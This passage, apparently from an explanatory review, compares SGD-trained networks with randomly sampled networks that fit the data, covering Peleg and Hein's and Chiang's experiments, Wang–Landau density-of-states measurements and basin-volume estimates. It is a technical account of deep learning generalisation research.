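With Chiang's starting weights, the two methods are less than a point apart. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, SGD makes less than a quarter as many errors as random fitting networks.

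Large starting weights stop the training early because they produce large outputs. In the gradient of the loss, each example's contribution is multiplied by

1 / (1 + e^g)

This factor is 0.38 when g is 0.5, about 0.00005 when g is 10 and about 2 × 10^−9 when g is 20. For a full-size LeNet, a rough calculation that ignores bias terms suggests that starting weights between −1 and 1 make the outputs about 1,100 times larger than Kaiming weights do. Once such a network labels a training image correctly, g is usually so large that the image has almost no further effect on the weights. Peleg and Hein tracked the size of the gradients and found that training effectively stopped soon after the network fitted the data. The decision boundary could then remain very close to some training images. With smaller starting weights, the gradients stay large enough for SGD to keep moving the boundary away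 from those images.

The scale of the weights makes no such difference to Guess and Check. Without bias terms, rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes the size of the outputs but not which one is largest. Drawing weights between −0.2 and 0.2 therefore gives exactly the same distribution of classifiers as drawing them between −1 and 1. Peleg and Hein's networks have bias terms, so the argument isn't exact for them. Even so, Guess and Check had similar test accuracy with both ranges and with uniform and Gaussian versions of Kaiming initialisation.

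Peleg and Hein also checked whether lower loss explains all of SGD's advantage. After one pass through the data, starting from Kaiming weights, the trained networks had normalised losses comparable to those of the random ones. SGD was still more accurate, both on average and within each loss bin. This contradicts the claim that the methods are equivalent at equal loss, at least on this task. After full training, the losses differed so much between the two methods that they considered a comparison within bins essentially impossible.

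The page for Chiang and colleagues' public code contains no response to these criticisms. Both groups agree that SGD has the higher average accuracy when the comparison ignores loss, so much of their disagreement is about whether a fair comparison should hold loss fixed.

### Training a network that already fits

An average accuracy of 82.8% doesn't by itself show that networks with 96% accuracy are rare among random fits. They could make up as much as 71% of those fits if all the others performed at chance.

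A further experiment makes that unlikely. Peleg and Hein took 500 LeNets that Guess and Check had already fitted to the 16 images and trained each one further with SGD. The networks already made no training errors, but SGD could still lower the loss. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and almost all of the networks improved. If most of them had already been at 96%, they would have had little room to improve.

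Networks that SGD trained from a random fit ended up with about the same losses and accuracies as those it trained from ordinary Kaiming weights. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks SGD reaches occupy only a small part of the volume of all networks with zero training error.

Whether this refutes the volume hypothesis depends on how accurate a "good" network has to be. If the standard is 96%, good networks are a minority of the posterior for this task, yet SGD still finds them. If the standard is well above chance, random fits meet it on average, since the prior lets them label about 83% of new images correctly after 16 examples, without any gradient descent. Networks trained with SGD make nearly four fifths fewer errors than these random fits.

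### Two ways to normalise the loss

The groups also reached opposite conclusions about width when they compared networks at equal loss. Chiang and colleagues found that wider random networks were more accurate, and took this as a sign that good solutions gain volume as networks grow. Peleg and Hein reproduced the trend with Chiang's normalisation but found the reverse with their own.

Both methods replace g in the loss formula with a rescaled version:

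Chiang and colleagues: g / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖)

Peleg and Hein: g / S

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer, and L is the number of layers. S is the steepest rate at which the difference between the network's two outputs changes with the input, measured at all training and test images.

S estimates the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change anywhere. Dividing g by the true constant gives a minimum distance to the decision boundary. For example, if g is 6 and the constant is 2, the image has to move by at least 3 units before g can fall to zero. This distance, called the geometric margin, depends only on the function the network computes. S can miss steeper places between the images, so dividing by S may overstate the margin, as Peleg and Hein acknowledge.

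For fully connected ReLU layers, the product of the weight norms is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, but it can be far larger, and the gap tends to grow with width. A layer that passes 16 positive numbers on unchanged has 16 weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its norm is 4. A layer that does the same for 64 numbers has a norm of 8, although it stretches its input no more than the first. If a network with a normalised g of 1 contains the narrower layer, replacing that layer with the wider one and ignoring the extra numbers later in the network leaves every prediction the same but halves the normalised g to 0.5. The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.47, which puts an identical classifier in a different bin.

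A wide network may therefore need a larger geometric margin than a narrow one to fall in the same bin under Chiang's normalisation. Accuracy within the bin would then rise with width even if average accuracy over all fitting networks stayed the same. Under Peleg and Hein's normalisation, the accuracy of random networks in a fixed bin fell with width. Some bins also contained no networks at certain widths, which makes the comparison harder.

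Peleg and Hein consider their normalisation more accurate, but they base their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all the fitting networks each method finds, which requires no normalisation. This measure is better here because it directly estimates the expected accuracy of one draw from the posterior.

### Width

By that measure, widening the networks improved SGD's results and made little difference to Guess and Check's. Peleg and Hein tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. The main tasks were telling 0s from 7s in MNIST and birds from ships in CIFAR10. For each training set size, they collected 100 fitting networks with each method and repeated the experiment with four different sets of training images.

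The MNIST versions of LeNet had between 269 and 43,746 parameters. Even the smallest could fit any labelling of the training sets in the main experiments. SGD became clearly more accurate as width increased, and its geometric margins grew. Guess and Check stayed at about the same accuracy, apart from a slight improvement for LeNet on CIFAR10 up to a third of the full width. The probability that a random network fits the training data also hardly changed with width.

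These results suggest that the benefit of width comes from SGD. They also support part of the volume argument, because a LeNet with 160 times as many parameters was no more prone to overfitting than the smaller one when Guess and Check chose the weights.

Narrow networks contain good solutions that SGD doesn't find from so few examples. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest networks on 400 images, the networks generalised well and fitted the training data perfectly. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find these solutions with less data, which would make large networks less necessary.

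### Depth

Depth had the opposite effect. Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet at a third of its full width and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer. On MNIST, this reduced the network from two convolutional and three fully connected layers (4,753 parameters) to one of each (198 parameters).

Adding layers made Guess and Check consistently less accurate. It also made SGD less accurate on harder tasks, such as telling 3s from 5s or classifying CIFAR10 images, but left its accuracy about the same on 0s and 7s. The deeper networks found by both methods had smaller geometric margins. Peleg and Hein attribute the drop in accuracy to the architecture, since it occurs even without gradient descent. The number of parameters alone probably isn't the cause, because widening the networks added far more parameters without making random fits worse.

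Random deep networks were also much less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. Alternatively, more of the deep networks may give every image the same label, as happens in wide ReLU networks with many layers, and so cannot fit training sets that contain both classes. This would lower the chance of a fit even if the functions were becoming simpler, though it wouldn't by itself explain why the networks that do fit are less accurate.

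Neither trend holds in every setting. The theorems in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* show that random fits get worse with width and better with depth, but they apply to matrix factorisation rather than image classification. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped random fits and depth had mixed effects in networks with binary weights and up to 600 training images. They suggest that these differences come from the particular networks and datasets.

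### How far the results reach

Both groups ran Guess and Check on only two classes and, with few exceptions, on at most 32 training images. Scherlis and Belrose describe the tasks in Chiang's study as very simple. Peleg and Hein's supplementary tests extend the range somewhat, to 128 images, but they use 0s and 7s, one of the easiest pairs of digits. In those tests, width still helped only SGD and depth still hurt only Guess and Check.

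Small training sets eliminate few mediocre networks. A network with 80% accuracy has about a 3% chance of fitting 16 examples, but only about a 4 × 10^−13 chance of fitting 128, so a poor result for random fits at 16 examples doesn't imply an equally poor one for larger training sets. Peleg and Hein make a similar point about depth. They note that deeper networks trained by SGD can generalise very well with enough data, and speculate that the same is true of Guess and Check, but testing this by direct sampling is impossible because it would take too many guesses.

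## Does the answer change with more training data?

Guess and Check becomes too slow long before a training set reaches an ordinary size. Some arrangements of atoms in materials are also too rare for random sampling to find, so physicists developed indirect ways to measure their volumes. Two groups have applied these methods to neural networks with ten classes and hundreds of training examples. One found that typical networks that fit the training data match or beat trained ones, while the other found that they do worse at every training set size tested, though the gap shrinks with more data.

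### The density of states

The density of states, g(A, Q), is the volume of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If each of N weights is either −1 or +1, this volume is a count, and the counts for all pairs (A, Q) add up to 2^N. Setting A to its maximum leaves only the fitting networks, and the share of their volume with test accuracy Q is

g(A_max, Q) / Σ g(A_max, Q′)

where the sum runs over all test accuracies Q′. A factor common to all the densities cancels, so relative densities are enough. If the density at 75% accuracy is e^20 times the density at 88%, Guess and Check returns a 75% network about 485 million times as often as an 88% one.

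Physicists usually work with the logarithm of the density, which they call entropy. A high-entropy set of weight settings is therefore a set with a large volume. (This is different from the entropy of a function's labels.)

Checking every weight setting is infeasible even for tiny networks. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perceptron with 100 binary weights. It has about 1.3 × 10^30 weight settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

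### The Wang–Landau algorithm

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which the physicists Wang and Landau published in 2001, is a random walk through weight space that corrects its own estimate of the density as it goes. It starts from a random weight setting and the guess that g(A, Q) = 1 everywhere, then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a small change, such as flipping a few randomly chosen binary weights, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
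2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise stay put.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at e (about 2.718), and record one more visit to that pair.
4. Once the visits are nearly even, for example when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average, reset the visit counts, replace f with its square root and carry on. Stop when f is very close to 1.

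If the walk visits each group equally often, that is a sign that its density estimates are right. Suppose there are two groups of weight settings, a common one with 1,000 members and a rare one with 10, and each step proposes one of the 1,010 settings at random. An ordinary random walk would spend 99% of its time in the common group. In the Wang–Landau walk, each visit to the common group raises that group's estimated density, which makes the walk less likely to accept a move back into it. From the common group, about 1% of proposals lead to the rare one, and the walk accepts them all. From the rare group, about 99% of proposals lead back. The walk spends half its time in each group when it accepts one in 100 of these returns, which happens when the ratio of the estimated densities is 100 to 1, the true ratio.

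The factor f controls how coarse the estimates are. At the start, each visit nearly triples an estimate, which moves the walk quickly into new regions but keeps the estimates from settling. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm of f had fallen to 2^−17, where one visit changes an estimate by less than 0.001%.

The Wang–Landau walk can measure volumes too small for direct sampling to find. Guess and Check has to hit a fitting network by chance, but the walk approaches such networks through ones that make five training errors, then four, then three. A fraction of 10^−600 is the product of 600 factors of 1/10, and a walk between neighbouring levels can easily measure a factor of 1/10. Each visit also multiplies the density estimate by f, so with f = e, about 230 more visits to one pair of accuracies than to another are enough to record a density ratio of 10^100.

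The walk normally yields only relative densities. Mele and colleagues recovered absolute counts by covering the whole range of training errors and scaling the total to 2^N, but they did not record test accuracy, so their results don't measure generalisation. Visiting every pair of accuracies equally often also doesn't guarantee that the walk has covered the weight space, because it may not have run long enough to reach a separate region with the same accuracies.

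### High-volume networks that beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied the method to networks with continuous weights. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as the atoms' energy. For their smallest networks they used a Wang–Landau walk of the kind described above. Changing one weight at a time is slow in a network with thousands of weights, because each change requires another evaluation of the network. For larger networks they therefore simulated the motion of all the atoms together, which updates every weight with about as much computation as one evaluation. This version needs quantities that vary smoothly with the weights, so for images they used a smoothed version of test accuracy.

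At each level of training loss, the preprint's experiments compare the average test performance of networks trained by SGD to that loss with either the test performance that takes up the most volume or the volume-weighted average test performance.

| Task | Training examples | Network | Adjustable parameters | High-volume networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two spirals of points apart | 40 | Fully connected, four sizes | 116 in the smallest | More accurate by a large margin in all eight experiments |
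| House prices | 730 | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 20 units | 6,661 | Clearly lower test loss |
| MNIST, ten classes | 250 | Five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | 362 | Generally more accurate, especially at low training loss |
| CIFAR10 | 2,500 | Ten-layer ResNet | 43,604 | Strong advantage |
| Electronic band gaps of polymers | About 449 | Small network on top of a fixed language model | 38,501 | Slightly lower or similar test loss |

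For the baselines, Yang and colleagues averaged 100 SGD runs for the spirals and for house prices, 200 for MNIST and 40 for polymers. They also tuned the training settings for house prices. They chose SGD over Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, because earlier studies had found that SGD usually generalises better.

On the spirals, the typical accuracy at high loss was about 50%, as expected from guessing between two classes. It rose quickly as the loss fell from about 0.6 to about 0.05, then levelled off. On MNIST, it started at 10%, as expected from guessing among ten classes, and rose as the loss fell from about 0.37 to about 0.02. The accuracy at high loss is a useful check on the method, because the largest volume there ought to belong to networks that have learned nothing.

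The polymer experiment provides less evidence about architecture than the other experiments do. Yang and colleagues used a language model already trained on roughly five million polymer descriptions and left it unchanged, so they measured volume only in the small network that turns its output into a prediction. If high-volume settings of that network generalise well, this is partly because of the features the language model learned in its earlier gradient-based training.

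Yang and colleagues conclude that, at the same low training loss, networks that generalise take up more of the parameter space than networks that don't. Their explanation, which is close to the one based on simplicity bias, is that a simple rule leaves more of the network free to vary. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, keeps this conclusion.

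These results support the volume hypothesis but are evidence against the idea that SGD samples fitting networks in proportion to their volume. If SGD did, its average accuracy at a given loss would match the volume-weighted average. In most of these experiments, SGD's average was lower.

### The advantage fades in wide networks

To study width, Yang and colleagues used a regression version of the spiral task, with 250 training points and networks with two hidden layers. They increased the width from 30 to 1,000 units, giving the largest network more than a million parameters. The high-volume networks had a clear advantage at width 30, but it shrank as the networks widened and had disappeared at 1,000. They found the same trend on house prices, MNIST and polymers, and the published paper also reports a larger advantage in narrower networks.

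This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD much more than it helps randomly sampled networks that fit the data, so high-volume solutions can beat SGD more easily when the network is narrow. Generalisation most needs explaining in large networks, and in the widest network tested the high-volume solutions were only about as good as the trained ones. That is still consistent with the volume hypothesis, which requires typical fitting networks to generalise well, but not better than trained ones.

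Yang and colleagues trained the comparison networks for the spiral regression task with Adam because SGD performed much worse, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the optimiser. A better optimiser might have reduced the advantage on tasks where they used only SGD.

### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues measured the joint density of training and test accuracy in networks whose weights are all −1 or +1. Their base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version added a second convolutional layer, and a wider version, with 151,862 weights, doubled the hidden units in the fully connected part. They trained each network on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, split equally among the ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 images.

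Pakman and colleagues made the calculation feasible by restricting the walks to networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a 10-percentage-point window that contained the peak of the density. They placed the window by trial and error, so they could have missed a second peak far outside it. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping parts of the window and occasionally exchanged networks, which helps a walk that is stuck in one region to escape. Each proposal flipped between three and nine weights. With 300 or 600 examples, computing a single density curve still took between 274 and 645 hours.

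For the trained networks, they used BinaryConnect, which keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for gradient updates but uses only its sign to compute the network's output. They ran it with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, and with SGD. Adam set the step sizes in both cases.

For the base network on MNIST with 30 examples, the accuracy with the largest volume was 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for full-batch gradient descent. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives all the results in percentage points. The three numbers in each cell are for 30, 300 and 600 training examples.

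| Dataset and network | Accuracy of typical random fits | Lead of full-batch gradient descent | Lead of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
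| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Every lead shrinks between 30 and 300 examples, usually by about half. Between 300 and 600, four leads grow. For the deeper network on MNIST, the lead of full-batch gradient descent grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points and that of SGD from 6.5 to 7.1. SGD's lead also grows for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. All four increases are smaller than the reported variation between training runs, which reaches 5.8 points for gradient descent on the deeper MNIST network, so they may be noise. Some of the decreases may be noise too. The strongest evidence that the lead keeps shrinking comes from full-batch gradient descent on the base and wider MNIST networks and the wider Fashion-MNIST network, where the training results varied by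 less than a point and the lead fell by three or four.

The gap in percentage points also shrinks partly because two accuracies that both approach 100% must approach each other. The relative difference in errors does not always shrink. For the base network on MNIST, full-batch gradient descent makes 42% fewer errors than typical random fits when there are 30 training examples, and 54% fewer when there are 600. Over that range, this percentage reduction grows for all three networks on MNIST but shrinks for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

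In all six rows of the table, full-batch gradient descent with 300 examples is more accurate than typical random fits with 600. A learner that relied on volume alone would therefore need more than twice as many examples to match it.

The less accurate networks still make up most of the fitting volume because they vastly outnumber the more accurate ones in the prior. Under the averaging argument, each training example multiplies the volume of 88.5%-accurate networks relative to 75%-accurate ones by 0.885/0.75, or 1.18. Over 600 examples, this comes to a factor of about 10^43. Since the less accurate networks still hold far more of the fitting volume, their volume in the prior must have been more than 10^43 times larger. A ratio that large is easily possible in a network with about 10^22,866 weight settings. More data should keep reducing the less accurate networks' share of the fitting volume.

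### Narrower peaks

More data also made the density curves narrower in every case Pakman and colleagues tested. Near its peak at Q*, the logarithm of the density is roughly a parabola:

ln g(A_max, Q) ≈ constant − (c/2) · (Q − Q*)²

Here c is the curvature, and the spread of test accuracies among random fits is 1/√c, so quadrupling the curvature halves the spread. Random fits to a larger training set therefore have test accuracies that are higher on average and closer together.

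Pakman and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture increasingly determines the result as data accumulates. They describe the networks that SGD finds with little data as atypical, because these networks lie far from the peak, where nearly all the volume is. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily make the trained networks more typical, because the peak also narrows as data accumulates. For the base network on MNIST, the gap to full-batch gradient descent falls by a factor of 2.2 between 30 and 600 examples. If the parabola held that far from the peak, a fivefold rise in curvature would leave the trained networks just as rare as before among the networks that fit the data.

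### Does data size reconcile the results?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein used very few examples and found that SGD did much better than random fits. By Pakman's account, Yang and colleagues worked in the "high sample regime" and found the reverse. Experiments on binary networks with 30 to 600 examples would then cover the transition between these two results.

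The trend within Pakman's experiments supports part of this account, but the training sets in Yang's experiments don't fit it well. Yang's MNIST test used 250 training images, fewer than the 300 at which Pakman's trained networks lead by 6 to 17 points. The spiral classification task used only 40 training points, barely more than Peleg and Hein's usual maximum, and high-volume networks still did much better. The CIFAR10 experiment, with 2,500 training images, best fits the "high sample" label.

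The studies also differ in many ways besides data size, as a comparison of their MNIST experiments shows.

| | Peleg and Hein | Pakman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Mostly up to 32 | 30 to 600 | 250 |
| Classes | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Parameters | 269 to 43,746 (LeNet) | 75,958 to 151,862 | 362 in the main experiment |
| Weights | Continuous | −1 or +1 | Continuous |
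| Networks compared | All with zero training error | All with zero training error | Those with equal training loss |
| Trained by | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent and SGD, both with Adam | SGD |
| Better test accuracy | Trained networks | Trained networks | High-volume networks |

Network size is a strong candidate explanation. Yang's MNIST network had only about 1.4 parameters per training image, while Pakman's base network had about 127 weights per image even with 600 examples. Yang and colleagues also varied the width while holding the data at 250 points, and this alone removed the advantage of high-volume networks. Pakman's results for SGD also suggest that size matters, since SGD's lead with 300 or 600 examples is larger in the wider network than in the base network on both datasets. Full-batch gradient descent shows no such pattern.

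The choice of training method matters about as much as a doubling of the data. For the base network on MNIST with 600 examples, full-batch gradient descent beats random fits by 13.5 points and SGD beats them by 6.7. With SGD alone, the advantage of training would have seemed nearly gone. Gradient descent cannot adjust binary weights directly, so it adjusts the real-valued copies instead. A different training method for binary networks could widen or narrow the gap between trained networks and random fits.

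The studies also differ slightly in which networks they compare. Pakman's density curves, like Guess and Check, cover every network with zero training error, including those that barely fit. Yang and colleagues compare networks at the same training loss, as Chiang and colleagues did with their loss bins. On both the spirals and MNIST, Yang and colleagues found that high-volume networks became more accurate as the loss fell, so requiring a low loss removes many mediocre networks from the comparison. A network drawn at random from all those that fit would probably do worse than Yang's results at the lowest losses suggest.

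Data size is therefore probably only one cause of the disagreement. In Pakman's experiments, gradient descent's lead shrinks with more data but never reverses, so more data alone has not produced Yang's result in any network. A decisive test would use one network with continuous weights, vary the number of examples from about 30 to several thousand, and compare random fits with a well-tuned optimiser under both criteria. Pakman and colleagues leave non-binary weights to future work.

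### Grokking as a slow move towards larger volume

All of these comparisons use networks measured after training stops, and in some tasks the stopping time makes a very large difference. In grokking, a network reaches almost perfect training accuracy while still failing on new data, then suddenly begins to generalise after much more training. Both the early and the late network fit the training data, so the fit cannot explain the change.

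Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, explain the delay by analogy with glass. A liquid that cools too quickly sets into a glass. Its molecules are trapped in a disordered arrangement and move only very slowly towards a more stable one. In the analogy, the weights are the molecules and the training loss is the energy. Fitting the training data corresponds to rapid cooling, which traps the network in a solution that memorises, and the late improvement corresponds to slow relaxation.

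This movement tends towards the solutions with more volume. Suppose that, at a given low loss, solutions that generalise have 1,000 times the volume of solutions that memorise. A walk that moves at random without raising the loss will eventually spend about 99.9% of its time among the solutions that generalise. But if the passage between the two regions is narrow, the walk may take a very long time to get through it.

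In an abstract for a physics meeting, the same group reports that high-volume networks have a much larger advantage in grokking tasks than in Yang's earlier experiments. The group also describes WanD, a "toy" optimiser based on the Wang–Landau method, which eliminates the delay before generalisation. WanD uses volume more directly than a density measurement does, because it steers towards high-volume states and finds solutions that generalise without first getting stuck.

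A competing explanation for the late rise in test accuracy is based on the size of the weights. Many training runs include weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step. After the network has fitted the data, this pull slowly shrinks its weights while it continues to fit the data, over a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. If solutions with smaller weights generalise better, this would explain the late rise without reference to volume.

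WanD doesn't constrain the weights, and the solutions it finds generalise despite having large weights. Zhang, Shang and colleagues present these as counterexamples to theories that attribute grokking solely to the weights moving into a favourable range of sizes. The counterexamples show that small weights aren't necessary for generalisation on these tasks, but they leave open whether weight decay causes the delayed improvement in ordinary training, because WanD is a different optimiser and could reach good solutions by a different route. Evidence that ordinary grokking is a drift towards larger volume would have to show ordinary training runs moving into higher-volume states as test accuracy rises, including runs without weight decay to push them there.

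## Are the regions around good solutions larger than those around bad ones?

Measuring the low-loss region around one trained network takes much less computation than sampling all of weight space. Several groups have used such measurements to test the volume hypothesis, although one region is only part of the total volume.

Small differences in width become enormous differences in volume when there are many weights. If two regions have the same shape but one is 1% narrower in every direction, its volume is 0.99^n times that of the other, where n is the number of weights. With two weights, the narrower region is about 2% smaller in volume, but with a million weights it is smaller by a factor of about 10^4365.

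### Training networks to be wrong

Researchers have to produce bad solutions deliberately to compare them with good ones. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) trained networks on correctly labelled images together with an "attack set" of wrongly labelled ones. A large network can fit both sets, but the wrong labels greatly reduce its accuracy on new images. They varied the size of the attack set and its weight in the loss to produce solutions with about 100% training accuracy but widely varying test accuracy.

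We can estimate the volume of the region around a solution from the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from it. If the curvature in some direction is h, a step of length s raises the loss by about ½hs², so the loss rises by ε at a distance of about √(2ε/h). The volume of the region where the loss rises by less than ε is therefore roughly proportional to the product of 1/√h over all directions. If a bad solution has ten times the curvature of a good one in 100 directions and the same curvature in the rest, its region is about 10^50 times smaller.

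Most directions around a trained network have a curvature close to zero, so Wu and colleagues used only the largest curvatures. They trained dozens of small convolutional networks with 3,781 parameters on 512 images from MNIST or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For a ResNet with about half a million parameters, trained on 10,000 CIFAR10 images, they used a cruder estimate of overall curvature. On all three datasets, solutions with lower test accuracy had higher curvature, which suggests smaller regions.

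The measure could not distinguish between solutions of similar accuracy, and Wu and colleagues call it only a rough estimate. Their hypothesis is also about a different region, the basin of attraction, which contains every starting point from which gradient descent reaches a given solution. The curvature at a solution doesn't show how far its basin extends.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, measured distances directly. They defined a basin as the nearby weight settings with a training loss below 0.1. From a trained network, they moved in a random direction until the loss reached 0.1 and recorded the distance r. Over many directions, this gives the volume:

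V = (volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions) × (average of r^n)

Huang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 normally on SVHN and another with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on additional images. The networks otherwise had the same architecture, initialisation and training settings. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2%. The researchers measured along 3,000 random directions around each solution and estimated that the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

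A modest difference in width may account for this figure. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 had 269,722 parameters. In a network of that size, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has 10^10,000 times the volume.

Huang and colleagues explain the link between width and accuracy by the distance between the decision boundary and the training examples. A small change to the weights moves the boundary slightly. If the boundary is far from the examples, their predicted labels stay the same. But a network that generalises badly may put each example on a small "island" of the right class, where even a slight movement of the boundary changes the predicted label.

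They tested this explanation on a task whose natural solution has a small margin. The data were red and blue points arranged in rings, which a circular boundary could separate. Trained networks consistently found the circle when the gap between the two inner rings was wide, but drew irregular boundaries around individual red points when it was narrow. This suggests that networks can miss a simple solution if it requires precise weights. However, the networks were trained with SGD, which may itself favour wide margins, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of volume.

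### The Occam factor

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect that solutions in wide regions will generalise better. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, approximate the marginal likelihood Z from the loss and curvature at one solution:

ln Z ≈ −C − ½ · Σ ln(hᵢ / h₀)

Here C is the total training loss at the solution, including a penalty for weights that are improbable under the prior. Each hᵢ is the curvature in one direction, and h₀ is the curvature contributed by a Gaussian prior, equal to 1 divided by the prior's variance.

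The second term is the logarithm of the Occam factor, roughly the fraction of the prior's weight settings that remain consistent with the data. If the curvature in one direction is 10,000 times h₀, the data leave about 1/100 of the prior's width in that direction. If this is true of 100 directions, the Occam factor is 10^−200. The formula therefore favours solutions that fit well without needing precise weights.

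Smith and Le tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. Their model had 785 parameters, and they trained it on 800 images of handwritten 0s and 1s. It could fit the training images perfectly whether the labels were true or random. On random labels, its estimated marginal likelihood was always lower than that of a model that guesses by coin flip. On true labels, it was higher than the coin-flip model's for a suitable prior variance, and it peaked at the variance that gave the lowest test loss.

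A volume calculated from the training data alone could therefore distinguish learning from memorisation. This model has only one minimum, so the volume around it is the total volume. A deep network has many separate minima, and Smith and Le point out that a full calculation would have to count them. They also couldn't compute the curvatures of a network with millions of weights.

### Why random directions miss most of the volume

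Scherlis and Belrose found that averaging r^n over random directions usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. The method is correct in principle, but the average depends almost entirely on directions in which r is very large, and a random sample is unlikely to include them.

For example, suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume is 10^500 times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the typical distance to the edge to about 1.4. Estimating the volume from that distance gives only about 10^148 times the ball's volume. Even the longest of 3,000 random directions would usually give only about 10^180 times.

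Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error with importance sampling. They sampled directions near the flatter axes more often, then divided each result by a factor that corrects for the uneven sampling. For the ellipsoid, stretching the random directions in proportion to the axes would make every sample return exactly 10^500. For real networks, they estimated which directions are flat from the squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already records during training.

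The correction can be checked without knowing the true volume, because the chance of overestimating it by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. A much larger estimate is therefore almost certainly better. The corrected estimates were larger for all three types of network tested. In practice they are still lower bounds, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close the estimates are to the true values.

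They also changed what counts as being in the same region. A nearby network had to give nearly the same output probabilities as the original, with an average Kullback-Leibler divergence below 0.01, instead of having a low training loss. The size of the region then measures how precisely the weights must be set to produce one particular behaviour. This criterion needs no labels and excludes networks that fit the training data but behave differently on the test inputs.

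They compared normally trained and "poisoned" versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR10. After training, the poisoned network had the smaller region under both the original and the corrected estimator. Its region was also smaller when they used only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved almost identically. A volume estimate can therefore reveal poor generalisation without examples the network gets wrong.

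For much of the run, however, the poisoned network had the larger region. Its region became smaller than the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poisoned loss at first slowed learning in general, then forced the network to memorise. Volume falls as a network learns more, whether or not what it learns is useful, so a network that has learned very little can also have a large region.

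They found a similar decline in Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, whose region shrank rapidly at the start of training and then more gradually. They estimated a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance that weights drawn from the initial distribution would behave like the trained model.

That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. Either the estimate is still far below the true volume, or many trained weights are very improbable under the initial distribution. The Pythia estimate also measures only how unlikely one behaviour is. To tell which kind of solution has more volume, we would need to compare it with an estimate for a badly generalising model that fits the same text equally well.

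### Better solutions in smaller regions

Comparisons between poisoned and normal networks are confounded because a poisoned network also has to fit extra labels, which could shrink its region even if those labels were correct. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tests this by comparing networks trained on extra correct labels with networks trained on extra wrong ones.

Extra data shrank the regions whether its labels were correct or wrong, but wrong labels shrank them more than the same number of correct ones. Part of the poisoning effect therefore comes from the labels being wrong. On MNIST and CIFAR10, wrong labels equal to about 3% of the original training set were generally enough to reduce the volume noticeably.

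The comparison with correct labels also produced an exception to the idea that networks in larger regions generalise better. The researchers trained one fully connected network on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000. The first reached 67.5% test accuracy and the second 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images, but the less accurate network had the larger region when the researchers measured both regions using the loss on those images alone.

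This result contradicts the claim that better solutions always have larger regions around them, but not the volume hypothesis as an account of what training finds. If the larger regions contain networks with 67.5% accuracy, a method that favours volume should find those networks when it has only 60 images. More data then eliminates those networks or shrinks their regions until the more accurate solutions have the largest regions left.

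On image datasets, the regions found by training shrank according to a rough power law:

largest radius ∝ D^α

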